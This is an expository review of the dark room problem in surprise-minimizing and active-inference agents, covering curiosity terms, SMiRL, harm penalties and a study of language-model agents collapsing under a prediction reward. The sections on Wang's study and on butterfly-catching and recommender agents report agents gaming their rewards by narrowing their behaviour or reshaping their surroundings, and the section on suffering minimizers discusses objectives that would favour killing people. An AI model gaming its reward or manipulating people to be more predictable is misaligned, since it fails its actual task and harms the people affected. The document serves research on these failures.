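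The sign in the corridor shows the effect when the agent has no special preferences and uses its own predictions as the model. The room is certain to be dark, so staying there has an expected surprise of zero. Each reading of the sign has a probability of 0.5, so entering the corridor has an expected surprise of 0.69 nats, and the agent stays in the room.

The size of this penalty depends on how the designer builds preferences into the model. If the preferences concern only observations and the agent updates its beliefs perfectly, the information gain cancels out of F_future. The penalty then disappears, but the agent still has no reason to seek information.

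Millidge and colleagues also compare the two candidates with surprisal under the agent's preferences. F_future is never smaller than the expected surprisal, so lowering it limits surprisal, as lowering free energy is supposed to do. Expected free energy is normally smaller than the expected surprisal by the information gain. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by learning more while its surprisal stays the same, so it is hard to describe the curiosity term as a consequence of minimizing surprisal.

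There are other ways to derive the information-gain term. Parr and Friston treat future observations as hidden states that will become known over time. They show that minimizing a generalized free energy then leads to the same form of beliefs about plans, without assuming that agents believe they will minimize expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues instead propose minimizing the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires, which also yields the term.

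*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) develops this into a general distinction between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. Suppose an agent's preferences give tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4. With an evidence objective, the agent maximizes the expected log probability of its drink, so it always orders tea. With a divergence objective, it minimizes the divergence between the distribution of its drinks and its preferences, so it orders tea six times in ten. A divergence objective therefore favours variety, and some of that variety brings information.

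Curiosity does follow from a divergence objective, but that objective is to match a desired future, which is a different aim from avoiding surprise. Adopting it means giving up the claim that avoiding surprise is enough to make the agent leave the dark room. Millidge and colleagues add that their analysis covers models with discrete time steps, and that a deeper connection might exist in continuous time.

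### Agents whose curiosity term kept them in place

The sign of the information term matters in practice. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built a series of agents that could move a shape up, down, left or right in a small image. The agents had to bring squares to the bottom-left corner and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. Over 500,000 training steps, a standard reinforcement learning program earned a total reward of about 50,000, while an agent that moved at random lost about 7,000.

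Champion and colleagues tried five scoring formulas with three ways of choosing actions. Only agents using the formula that counted reward alone solved the task. The agent that minimized their main version of expected free energy learned to predict the results of "down" confidently, but not those of the other moves. They infer that it kept choosing "down" and gathered too little data about the other moves.

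This happened because the formula added the divergence between the state the agent had predicted and the state it inferred from the next image, then subtracted the reward. The divergence term was meant to encourage exploration, but it made wrong predictions count against an action. It therefore created a dark room, in which the agent could keep its score low by repeating one action until it predicted the results well. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while every other action's average was negative.

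This result shows how easily an implementation can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about agents that are rewarded for information. One of the other formulas did reward a fall in uncertainty and also failed to solve the task, but its training broke down numerically in at least one of the three settings, so it wasn't a fair test. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right formula for curiosity in agents built from neural networks is still an open question.

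*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that store what they learn in a graph that people can read. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(ζG), where G is the action's expected free energy and the sign of ζ is an explicit choice. A negative ζ favours actions with low G, which is the usual rule in active inference, and a positive ζ favours actions with high G. When ζ is 0, the agent acts at random.

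In the exploration phase, Pazem and colleagues gave the agent no goal and set its preferences equal to its own predictions, averaged over the actions it might take. The score then reduces to a kind of information gain: how much knowing the action changes the prediction of what comes next. With a negative ζ, the agent would seek the least information and stay where it expected the least surprise. They identify this as the dark room problem and solve it by making ζ positive.

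The same change has the opposite effect when the preferences specify a target. A negative ζ then makes the agent explore and pursue the target, while a positive ζ confines it to places it already knows. Pazem and colleagues tested both cases in a three-by-three grid where several squares smelled the same, so agents had to work out their position from their past moves. They measured how many observations in a row an agent could predict correctly by the end of training. Agents that acted at random averaged 60, and the best-tuned agents reached 69. The best ζ was −3 for agents with a target and +1 for agents that explored first.

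At +3, the figures fell to 28 for agents with a target and 50 for those that explored first. Pazem and colleagues suggest that the agents with a target stayed in a region they could predict, while those that explored first chased new information so greedily that they didn't revisit places often enough to remember them. Too much curiosity was therefore harmful as well. Random movement also did well, which suggests that such a small grid is a weak test of curiosity, because an agent can find everything in it by chance.

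### The noisy TV

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by getting stuck in front of something unpredictable. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) traces this problem through the history of artificial curiosity. Early designs rewarded an agent for surprising observations, on the assumption that a large prediction error meant there was something to learn. But pure noise keeps the error high forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows random images to a curious agent.

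Suppose a television shows one of two pictures with equal probability at each step. Even an agent that knows the odds has a surprisal of 0.69 nats each time. If prediction error is its reward, it earns 0.69 per step for as long as it watches, so in a house where it can predict everything else, it will never leave the television.

Later designs reward learning instead. Some reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls. The television's error stays at 0.69, so it offers no progress to reward. Others reward information gain about how the world works. If the agent starts out thinking that every possible frequency for the first picture is equally likely, its first look at the screen has an expected information gain of 0.19 nats. After it has seen each picture 50 times, the expected gain from another look is only about 0.005 nats. The agent soon has more to learn elsewhere,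 although each picture is still as surprising as before.

Whether this solution works depends on what the agent is learning about. If its model treats the picture on the screen as a hidden state that changes at random at every step, each look tells the agent which picture is showing and yields 0.69 nats of information, however many times it has looked before. The expected free energy formula given above measures information about hidden states, so it does not rule out this trap. *Scaling active inference* (2019) adds a separate term for information about the parameters of the agent's model, which represent lasting regularities. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) also builds on a definition of curiosity as information about parameters.

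Pazem and colleagues describe a similar risk in their score, which rewards uncertainty about the next state. That uncertainty may be high because the agent has not yet learned what an action does, or because the action has random results. An agent guided by this score alone could keep choosing the random action. Millidge and colleagues' divergence objective has a related weakness, because it gives a bonus for states in which observations are hard to predict. If the agent likes both pictures equally, this bonus is 0.69 nats for each step in front of the television.

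### How far ahead the agent looks

Sun and Firestone replied to the letter by asking how far into the future people are supposed to minimize expected free energy: "A day? A lifetime?" The letter refers only to long temporal horizons and extended sequences, and they object that such flexible terms could accommodate almost any result. In the example where exploring takes 20 steps to yield a net benefit, an agent that looks 10 steps ahead stays in the room and one that looks 100 steps ahead leaves. If a theorist can choose the horizon after seeing what the agent did, both outcomes confirm the theory.

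The objection is less serious for artificial agents, because their designers have to choose a specific horizon. Pazem and colleagues also trained agents on a task where a light comes on and the agent must wait one step before pressing a lever for food. With a horizon of two steps, the agents that had learned the task's structure preferred to wait and then press. With a horizon of one step, only the final press would have seemed useful, and the agents would have had no reason to prefer waiting first. For animals and people, someone would have to measure the horizon independently, and neither side of the exchange explains how.

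Seth and colleagues answer the general charge that the free-energy principle is untestable by calling it a framework, which can't be tested directly. They say that particular models built with it do make testable predictions, for example about eye movements. Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever", since one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain in detail behaviour such as riding rollercoasters or reading poetry, which they describe as rare. Sun and Firestone reply that art, adventure and personal growth are central to human life, and that a theory of everything about the mind should cover them.

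One of their examples is a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, with little time left to benefit from better predictions. If people explore only to reduce later surprise, the patient has little reason to go. An agent with a separate information-gain term could still take the trip, because the term rewards learning even on the last step, but that agent is no longer just minimizing surprise. Neither version explains why people replay favourite songs, so the theory has to appeal to the listener's preferences.

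## What happens when artificial agents are trained to minimize surprise

Most of the agents discussed so far had preferences or a curiosity term supplied by evolution or a designer. Reinforcement learning can test surprise minimization on its own by making low surprise the only reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built such agents in *SMiRL*, and many of them learned to do something useful. In later experiments with calmer surroundings, similar agents stood still. In 2026, language-model agents trained with a related reward for correct predictions learned to predict almost perfectly but completed no tasks.

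### How SMiRL works

SMiRL is short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". The agent begins each episode with almost no expectations and forms them from what it sees. After each action, it receives the reward

r = ln p(s),

where s is the new state and p is a probability distribution fitted to the states seen so far in the episode. The program then adds the new state to its record and fits the distribution again. The reward is the surprisal with its sign reversed, so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones.

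Suppose one square of a Tetris board has been empty in 9 of the 10 steps so far. The square contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward if it is empty at the next step, and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if a block fills it. In its simplest form, the method treats the squares as independent and adds up their contributions.

The same state can be surprising at step 5 and familiar at step 500, so the agent also sees the current distribution and the number of steps taken. This lets it plan to make a state familiar by staying there. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. Building exposes the robot to new states for a while, but conditions inside the shelter are more predictable than those outside.

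A SMiRL agent has no lasting expectation of light, food or variety, so Friston's answer to the dark room problem doesn't apply to it. A designer can give the agent expectations by adding chosen states to its record before the episode starts. Berseth and colleagues did this in Tetris with a picture of a box and a picture of a checkerboard, and the agent stacked its blocks to resemble them. The pictures worked as preferences, much like P\* in active inference.

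### Tetris, Doom and falling robots

The SMiRL agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without ever receiving the game's own reward. It stopped dying and did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid deaths. Completed rows disappear, so clearing them keeps the board close to how it has looked before. Two novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse during training.

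The agent also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom. When it controlled a simulated two-legged robot, it braced itself at the edge of a cliff and kept its balance on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off both. On a small platform moving backwards, the SMiRL robot jumped forward to stay on longer, but it learned a good walking gait only when Berseth and colleagues added a reward for novelty.

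Exploration mattered even more in a maze where enemies chased the agent. A room at the far end was safe, but the doors leading to it moved between episodes. SMiRL alone did not explore enough in training to find the room. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. This fits Seth and colleagues' argument that an agent minimizing surprise over the long run will make this kind of trade-off, although here the agent needed a separate incentive to discover that it was worthwhile.

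Surprise minimization also helped when added to a task reward. On the harder tasks, such as walking, adding the SMiRL reward sped up learning considerably and reduced falls. Falling is both bad for the task and unusual for a robot that mostly stays upright, so both rewards discouraged it.

### Why calm environments produce idle agents

Berseth and colleagues chose environments they call unstable, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, for example, pieces keep falling and the board fills up. In terms of the first section's argument, these environments penalize the no-op because it leads to unfamiliar states. The agent has to act to keep its surroundings predictable.

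In a calm environment, an idle agent sees the same thing at every step. The probability it gives to that observation approaches 1, so its reward approaches 0. With yes-or-no observations, like the squares of a board, 0 is the highest possible reward in a step, so no action can do better than standing still.

To measure this difference, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states, or how varied they were, under SMiRL, under a novelty-seeking method and under a random policy. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 lower than the random policy's, while the novelty seeker's was 1.5 higher. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's was 2.9 lower and the novelty seeker's was 17.2 higher. Most of the Atari games they examined looked more like Berzerk, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on them.

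Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested the prediction in two small worlds. In a maze where only the agent moved, a surprise minimizer learned to stand still, while a surprise maximizer learned to reach the goal. In the other world, butterflies wandered around the map at random. The minimizer caught them, because each catch left fewer moving things to surprise it, and the maximizer learned to leave them alone.

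The result is good evidence that surprise minimization can look like skill in one environment and like the dark room problem in another, so an agent's success in Tetris is a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere. A designer would have to know in advance that the environment will stay disorderly and that the agent will impose order in the way people want.

### Agents that both raise and lower surprise

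Rewarding both high and low surprise doesn't solve the problem if the two rewards are just added together. If an agent receives a·ln p(s) for familiarity and −b·ln p(s) for novelty, its total reward is (a − b)·ln p(s), so it minimizes surprise if a is larger and maximizes it if b is larger.

In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) kept the objectives of raising and lowering surprise apart by giving one neural network a set of skills for each. The agent used the surprise-raising skills in the first half of each practice episode and the surprise-lowering skills in the second half. It could draw on either set when it later received a real task. On a standard benchmark for this kind of practice, the mixture did better than earlier methods that only maximized surprise. The fixed schedule removes the need to guess whether an environment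 is calm, but the agent still needs a task reward to learn which skills are useful.

Hugessen and colleagues instead let the agent choose at the start of each episode. Their program first measures the entropy H_rand of the states that a random agent visits. After each episode, it scores the chosen direction by

|H − H_rand| / |H_rand|,

where H is the entropy the agent produced. The program then favours the direction with the higher score, while occasionally trying the other one. Suppose a random agent produces an entropy of 100, a minimizer 60 and a maximizer 110. The scores are 0.4 and 0.1, so the program will mostly choose to minimize. The idea is that an agent that differs greatly from a random one must be controlling its surroundings.

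This agent did well in the maze by raising surprise and in Tetris by lowering it. In the large butterfly world, it lowered surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. But in the small one, where even a random agent caught most of them, it settled on raising surprise. When Hugessen and colleagues packed the large world with butterflies, the agent learned to avoid them, because that was now the best way to differ from a random agent. The score measures how much the agent controls its environment, whether or not anyone wants that control.

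A third approach uses one reward that changes its effect as the agent learns. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, start from the objective

U = (expected information gain about how the world works) − λ × (unpredictability that learning cannot remove).

As long as there is much to learn, the first term dominates and the agent explores. Once it has learned a region, the information gain disappears and the agent prefers actions with predictable results. The PRIME method approximates these quantities by counting visits and measuring how variable the outcomes are. The experiments used small versions of the maze and butterfly worlds, with 15 runs for each method.

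| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement (rewards states on which several models disagree) | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND (rewards prediction error) | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds with the same settings, but so did RND, an older curiosity method. The maze column does not show that PRIME's success rate later fell to about 4% by the end of training. Every other agent without a task reward declined as well, while an agent trained on the task reward kept reaching the exit in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected the decline, because an agent that has learned the maze has no further reason to visit the exit. They suggest using such agents at their peak, as a starting point for training on a real task.

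### Rewarding language models for correct predictions

Designers sometimes add a small reward at every step to try to speed up the training of language-model agents, such as a reward for predicting what the agent will observe next. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this practice in 74 training runs, a few of which were unfinished when the paper appeared. Nearly all of the runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The main test was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and the second was WebShop, a simulated online shop. Wang also used an artificial world of rooms and devices with hidden rules.

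At each step, the model predicted simple features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program checked the prediction and gave it an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for step t was

c(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}),

with the coefficient c normally set to 0.1. The agent thus gained when its accuracy rose and lost when it fell. In ALFWorld, completing the task earned 10.

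All eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs that used standard training and kept this reward throughout collapsed, even though the reward totals at most 0.1 per episode. Increases and decreases in the score cancel over an episode except for the first and last scores, Φ_0 and Φ_T, so the total is c(Φ_T − Φ_0).

In ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4%, then fell to zero by training step 85 of 150. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero at step 65, and the smallest model reached zero at step 30. By the end of training, all three predicted their observations with 1.0 accuracy, used all 50 steps allowed and completed no tasks.

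When Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, it visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy model. But only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy model, so the collapsed model would have scored better on an evaluation that measured only errors and prediction accuracy.

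Training failed differently in WebShop. In the version with 1,000 products, the model trained with the prediction reward barely improved and finished with a success rate of 1.0%, compared with 60.4% without the reward. In the version with 1.18 million products, it matched ordinary training for about 60 steps, then its success rate collapsed to 0.5%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary training.

### How the coefficient cancels

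The cause is how the training method compares attempts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), like Li and Shi's training method, compares each attempt's return with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the returns are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the attempt.

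Suppose every attempt in a group fails, and leave aside other penalties for now. Write C for the task reward they all share and s_i for the total change in accuracy during attempt i. The return of that attempt is

R_i = C + c·s_i.

If s̄ is the group's average change in accuracy, the average return is C + c·s̄. Subtracting it removes C:

R_i − R̄ = c(s_i − s̄).

Multiplying every score by c also multiplies their spread by c. If σ_s is the standard deviation of the accuracy changes, the standard deviation of the returns is therefore c·σ_s. The advantage is

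A_i = c(s_i − s̄) / (c·σ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s.

The coefficient cancels out, so making the prediction reward ten times smaller leaves the advantages unchanged, unless the differences become so small that a tiny constant in the denominator or another part of the reward dominates.

For example, suppose four failed attempts have accuracy changes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With c = 0.1, the best return is 0.03 above average and the standard deviation is 0.0258, so its advantage is 1.16. With c = 0.01, both numbers are ten times smaller, so the advantage is still 1.16. If the first attempt had instead completed the task and earned 10, its advantage would be 1.50 and the three failures would all have advantages within 0.01 of −0.50, so the prediction reward would barely affect the result.

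The effect was larger in Wang's runs because the program compared individual steps instead of whole attempts. A group of four attempts contained up to 200 steps, and one unusual value among 200 can have an advantage of about 14, compared with 1.5 among four. Limiting the episode's total to 0.1 therefore gave no protection. The total stayed small, but the program amplified the rises and falls in accuracy from step to step.

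Wang checked the algebra in three runs, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. All three collapsed, and the largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse either. With groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts, success reached zero at steps 85, 135 and 80.

Once prediction dominates, training favours familiar places and repeated actions, so the agent completes fewer tasks. More groups then consist only of failures, which gives prediction even more influence. In the two runs where Wang directly tracked the share of all-failure groups, it rose to 100%.

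The prediction reward is the more likely cause of the collapse. The program could instead have been amplifying the 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, but the ordinary runs had the same penalty and did not collapse.

### Prevention worked and late repair did not

The simplest remedy was to subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation. The coefficient then keeps its intended effect, and the best of the four failed attempts in the example has an advantage of 0.03 instead of 1.16. Another remedy was to discard groups in which every attempt failed. A third was to reduce the prediction reward to zero early in training, while the agent was still improving.

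The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. The first column averages the last six checks during training, which used 32 tasks each. The second column gives the results of a larger test of the final model.

| Training | Success in the last six checks | Success on 140 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, average subtracted only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
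| No prediction reward, average subtracted only | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-failure groups discarded | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward withdrawn early | 40.1% | Not tested |

All three remedies prevented the collapse, but none gave evidence that the prediction reward helped. Subtracting only the average worked at least as well without the prediction reward as with it. Discarding the failed groups lowered scores by about ten points in the training checks, perhaps because it removed 23% to 77% of the data at each step. In the larger test, the difference was only about two points.

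Repairs made after the decline had begun all failed. Wang continued training a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model for 120 steps, but it did not recover. In another run, the coefficient fell slowly to zero, but the decline started while the coefficient was still about 0.068, and about 30 final steps with almost no prediction reward did not reverse it. Wang also stopped dividing by the standard deviation when training a model that had been failing for 70 steps. The largest advantages dropped from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but the model failed every task in all 11 checks over the next 50 steps.

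By then, the agent's prediction accuracy was constant, so the reward for changes in accuracy was close to zero and no longer kept the agent stuck. The agent stayed stuck because every attempt failed in the same way, which left training with no better attempt to reinforce. Detecting a collapse early could therefore be valuable. Wang's warning rule checked for less varied outputs, prediction accuracy of at least 0.95 and episodes close to the maximum length. It flagged all three collapses in Wang's tests, 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

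### What the prediction experiments leave open

The dark room effect seems to require a score that the agent can improve by making its experience more predictable, not just a noisy reward. When Wang replaced the accuracy score with random numbers that varied just as much, success fell to 23.4%, but the model did not get stuck at zero. Three training methods that do not divide by the spread within a group also avoided collapse under the prediction reward. The danger therefore came from combining this reward with a method that does, and Wang notes that other work has used prediction rewards successfully.

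Training the model to write correct predictions as a separate exercise, without rewarding them, gave mixed results. With 4 billion parameters, three runs scored between 52.1% and 68.6% on the 140 tasks, compared with 40.7% to 48.6% for ordinary training. However, a run in which the model practised writing random, unrelated words scored 87.1%, so better knowledge of the environment probably doesn't explain the gain. With 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs with correct predictions collapsed to zero, and the third scored 85.0% on the larger test. The algebra above can't explain the two collapses, because the exercise did not pass through the group comparison.

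The main result is convincing for the setup Wang studied, since changing one step of the calculation turned near-total failure into normal performance. It is less clear how far the result extends, because all of the comparisons used one family of models and one type of prediction reward, with about a quarter of the usual amount of training for ALFWorld. Wang ran most of the variants only once, and ordinary runs of the 4-billion-parameter model differed by about eight points on the larger test, so small differences between the remedies are weak evidence that one works better than another.

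### Making the world easier to predict

Wang's agents achieved predictability by narrowing their own behaviour, while the agents that caught butterflies removed the hard-to-predict things from their environment. Biologists have a related concept, niche construction, for the ways organisms change their surroundings to suit themselves.

Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) modelled niche construction with active inference in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*. Their example is a desire path, the track that appears when people keep cutting across the grass. A simulated agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid. It preferred to avoid closed squares but could see only whether the square it stood on was open. Each visit made a square more likely to appear open, just as walking on long grass makes it easier to walk on.

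The outcome depended on how quickly the agent and the grid changed. Both had counts of evidence for "open" and "closed", and a high starting count made either one slow to change. A closed square that starts with a count of 1 for "closed" and 0 for "open" appears open with probability 3/4 after three visits. If the count for "closed" starts at 16 instead, the probability is 3/19, or about 0.16.

An agent that learned quickly in a grid that changed slowly found the existing open route. An agent that learned slowly in a grid that changed quickly kept walking straight towards its goal and wore a new path without knowing it. When the agent learned quickly and the grid also changed quickly, the agent concluded that a square was closed after a single visit and never returned, so it missed the shortcut it had helped to create.

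Changing the environment did not always reduce surprise. Bruineberg and colleagues compared four combinations of learning speed and grid changeability over a longer period, and the quick learner in the slow-changing grid had the lowest free energy. In a grid that changed easily, a quick learner kept altering the world it was trying to predict. The agents changed the grid as a side effect of walking to a destination. The simulation is evidence that an agent with fixed expectations can reshape its surroundings to fit them, but not that it will plan to do so.

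Recommender systems raise the same issue, with people as the environment. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to choose a football video or a cooking video. Even a system that predicts these odds correctly averages 0.69 nats of surprisal per choice. If its recommendations lead the viewer to choose football 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.33. Over 100 choices, total surprisal falls by about 37 nats, although the system's model of the viewer is no more accurate.

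Whether a system has an incentive to make people more predictable depends on its training. A model that learns to predict choices from a fixed set of old records can't change those records, so it has no incentive to influence anyone. The incentive appears when training also rewards recommendations for making later choices easier to predict. A narrower feedback loop can arise even without that incentive. For example, the system shows more football because it predicts that football will do well, the viewer picks from what is shown, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

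*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) provides a theoretical model of how recommender systems might influence users' opinions. In the model, people on a social network sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to keep their opinions from drifting too far from where they began. The platform benefits when users consume more, so it prefers passive users who accept its recommendations. Users can limit the drift, but only by consuming less.

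This gives a platform a reason to prefer people who don't resist its influence, but the reason is their consumption, not how accurately it can predict their behavior. The result also comes from a mathematical model and doesn't establish that real recommender systems make their users more predictable. Testing that would require comparing similar people with and without the recommendations, and checking whether the choices of those who received them remain easier to predict when both groups can choose from the same wide selection. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a viewer who had few options for one whose tastes have narrowed.

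## How the definition of harm decides whether an agent acts

A surprise minimizer loses reward for unlikely observations no matter what caused them. A designer who penalizes harm has to decide whether to penalize all harm or only harm the agent causes. Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law" forbids robots both to harm humanity and to let humanity come to harm through inaction. A robot can obey the first part by doing nothing, but the second part requires it to act whenever it could prevent harm, and some ways of preventing harm are terrible.

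### If all harm counts

Suppose an agent's score is the negative of the total future suffering in the world. Doing nothing then scores badly, because people go on suffering from illness, accidents and conflict. The agent has a reason to cure diseases and prevent wars, but also to kill anyone who could suffer. If a patient faces 100 units of suffering and a cure would prevent 60, the cure leaves 40 and a painless death leaves 0. This is environment-narrowing, as with the kitchen robot that shut out the cat, except that the agent removes the people its designer wanted to protect.

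Philosophers know this problem as an objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Karl Popper had proposed aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People would certainly suffer somewhat if they lived out their lives, so negative utilitarianism would give the ruler a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought the same reasoning would justify murder, even if it hurt a little, because the illness and toothache ahead of most people outweigh the brief pain of being killed.

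Popper also had principles against tyranny and in favour of tolerance, which might forbid the ruler to act. Smart answered that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the weapon was used. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, argued in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not interpret Popper this way. That may well be fair to Popper, but charitable interpretation doesn't help with a program, which optimizes the objective its designers wrote down even if they meant something else.

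Knutsson (2017) replies that traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, can also imply that someone should kill everyone. Suppose the beings now on Earth would have 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and someone could kill them all and create others with 200 and 60. A traditional utilitarian should do it because the total rises from 80 to 140, but a negative utilitarian should not because suffering would triple. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal.

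This is a good reply to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of the traditional kind, but it doesn't make a suffering minimizer any safer. It suggests that an agent whose objective included happiness would still have a reason to kill everyone, though in different circumstances. Utilitarians also point out that killing is rarely the best option in real life. That is less reassuring about an agent with much greater abilities than about people, who have no painless weapon.

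### If only harm the agent causes counts

The obvious remedy is to penalize only the harm that the agent causes. On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

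Here a is the action, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The formula compares the agent's action with a default action, ā. Y_ā is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and the sum runs over its possible values, y\*. Because of the maximum with 0, only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action count as harm, and the opposite cases count separately as benefit.

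The agent predicts an action's harm by averaging h over the possible outcomes. The difference between the action's expected utility and that of the default action equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that half of all patients survive untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Among 100 patients, Treatment 1 saves 30 of the 50 who would have died and kills nobody, while Treatment 2 saves 40 of them but kills 10 of the 50 who would have lived. Under either treatment, 80 patients survive.

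If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. With no treatment as the default action, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that only maximizes survival is indifferent between them, though doctors systematically prefer the first. Richens and colleagues therefore replace utility with a harm-penalized utility,

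V = U − λh,

where λ is the penalty weight. Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

### Why a large penalty weight selects the default action

The default action always has zero harm. Suppose the agent takes it and the outcome is y. The outcome that would have followed the default action is then the one that did follow it, so y\* = y with probability 1. The formula gives

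max{0, U(ā, x, y) − U(ā, x, y)} = 0.

The default action's score is therefore its ordinary utility, whatever the value of λ. An action with some expected harm scores lower than the default action once

λ > (E[U | a] − E[U | ā]) / E[h | a].

For treatment 2, this threshold is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.1 = 3. Treatment 1 has no threshold because it harms nobody. A large enough λ makes the agent choose the default action unless it has a harmless alternative that is at least as good. Few useful actions are completely harmless, so if the default action is the no-op, a large λ will usually give the agent an incentive to do nothing.

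If guidelines require treatment 1, a designer can make that the default action instead of the no-op. Leaving patients untreated then has an expected harm of 0.3, because 30 of every 100 untreated patients die when treatment 1 would have saved them. A large λ now makes the agent treat everyone, but it also makes the agent stick to the guidelines. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.16 relative to treatment 1, and even a new treatment that saved more people overall would incur a penalty if it failed some patients whom treatment 1 would have saved.

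### Harm aversion in investing and medicine

Penalizing harm can keep an agent active where penalizing risk would not. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

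A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. Once that multiple passes about 0.003, it cancels the investment, because the variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause and withdrawing lowers the penalty. It never makes the clever trade, although that trade could only help Alice. A harm-averse assistant whose default action is to leave the investment alone makes the trade once λ passes about 12. If the trade weren't available, it would leave the investment alone.

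Richens and colleagues also applied the method to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They used a model, fitted to results from randomized trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose. The default action was to give no drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Compared with the most effective dose, lower doses could cut expected harm by 50% with a 0.2% loss of effect, or by 90% with a 2% loss.

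The agent prescribed 17.3 mg even at λ = 100 because the expected improvement was at least 100 times the expected harm. But the calculation counted harm only when a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug. It left out side effects, which could make the expected harm much larger and bring the agent closer to prescribing nothing.

### Why a penalty on outcomes is not enough

A designer can avoid counterfactuals by giving a lower score to deaths after treatment 2 than to deaths after treatment 1, but this works only until circumstances change. Suppose a new strain of the disease makes treatment 1 kill patients who would have lived, while treatment 2 becomes harmless and the recovery rates stay equal. The agent would then prefer treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one, because the fixed scores still penalize deaths after treatment 2 more.

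Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. If a person's utility depends on outcomes and not just on the agent's action, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can always cause an agent that maximizes expected utility to choose a strictly harmful action. The same holds for any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, including one learned from human ratings, even if the agent retrains after the change. An agent that maximizes U − λh with a positive λ never chooses a strictly harmful action.

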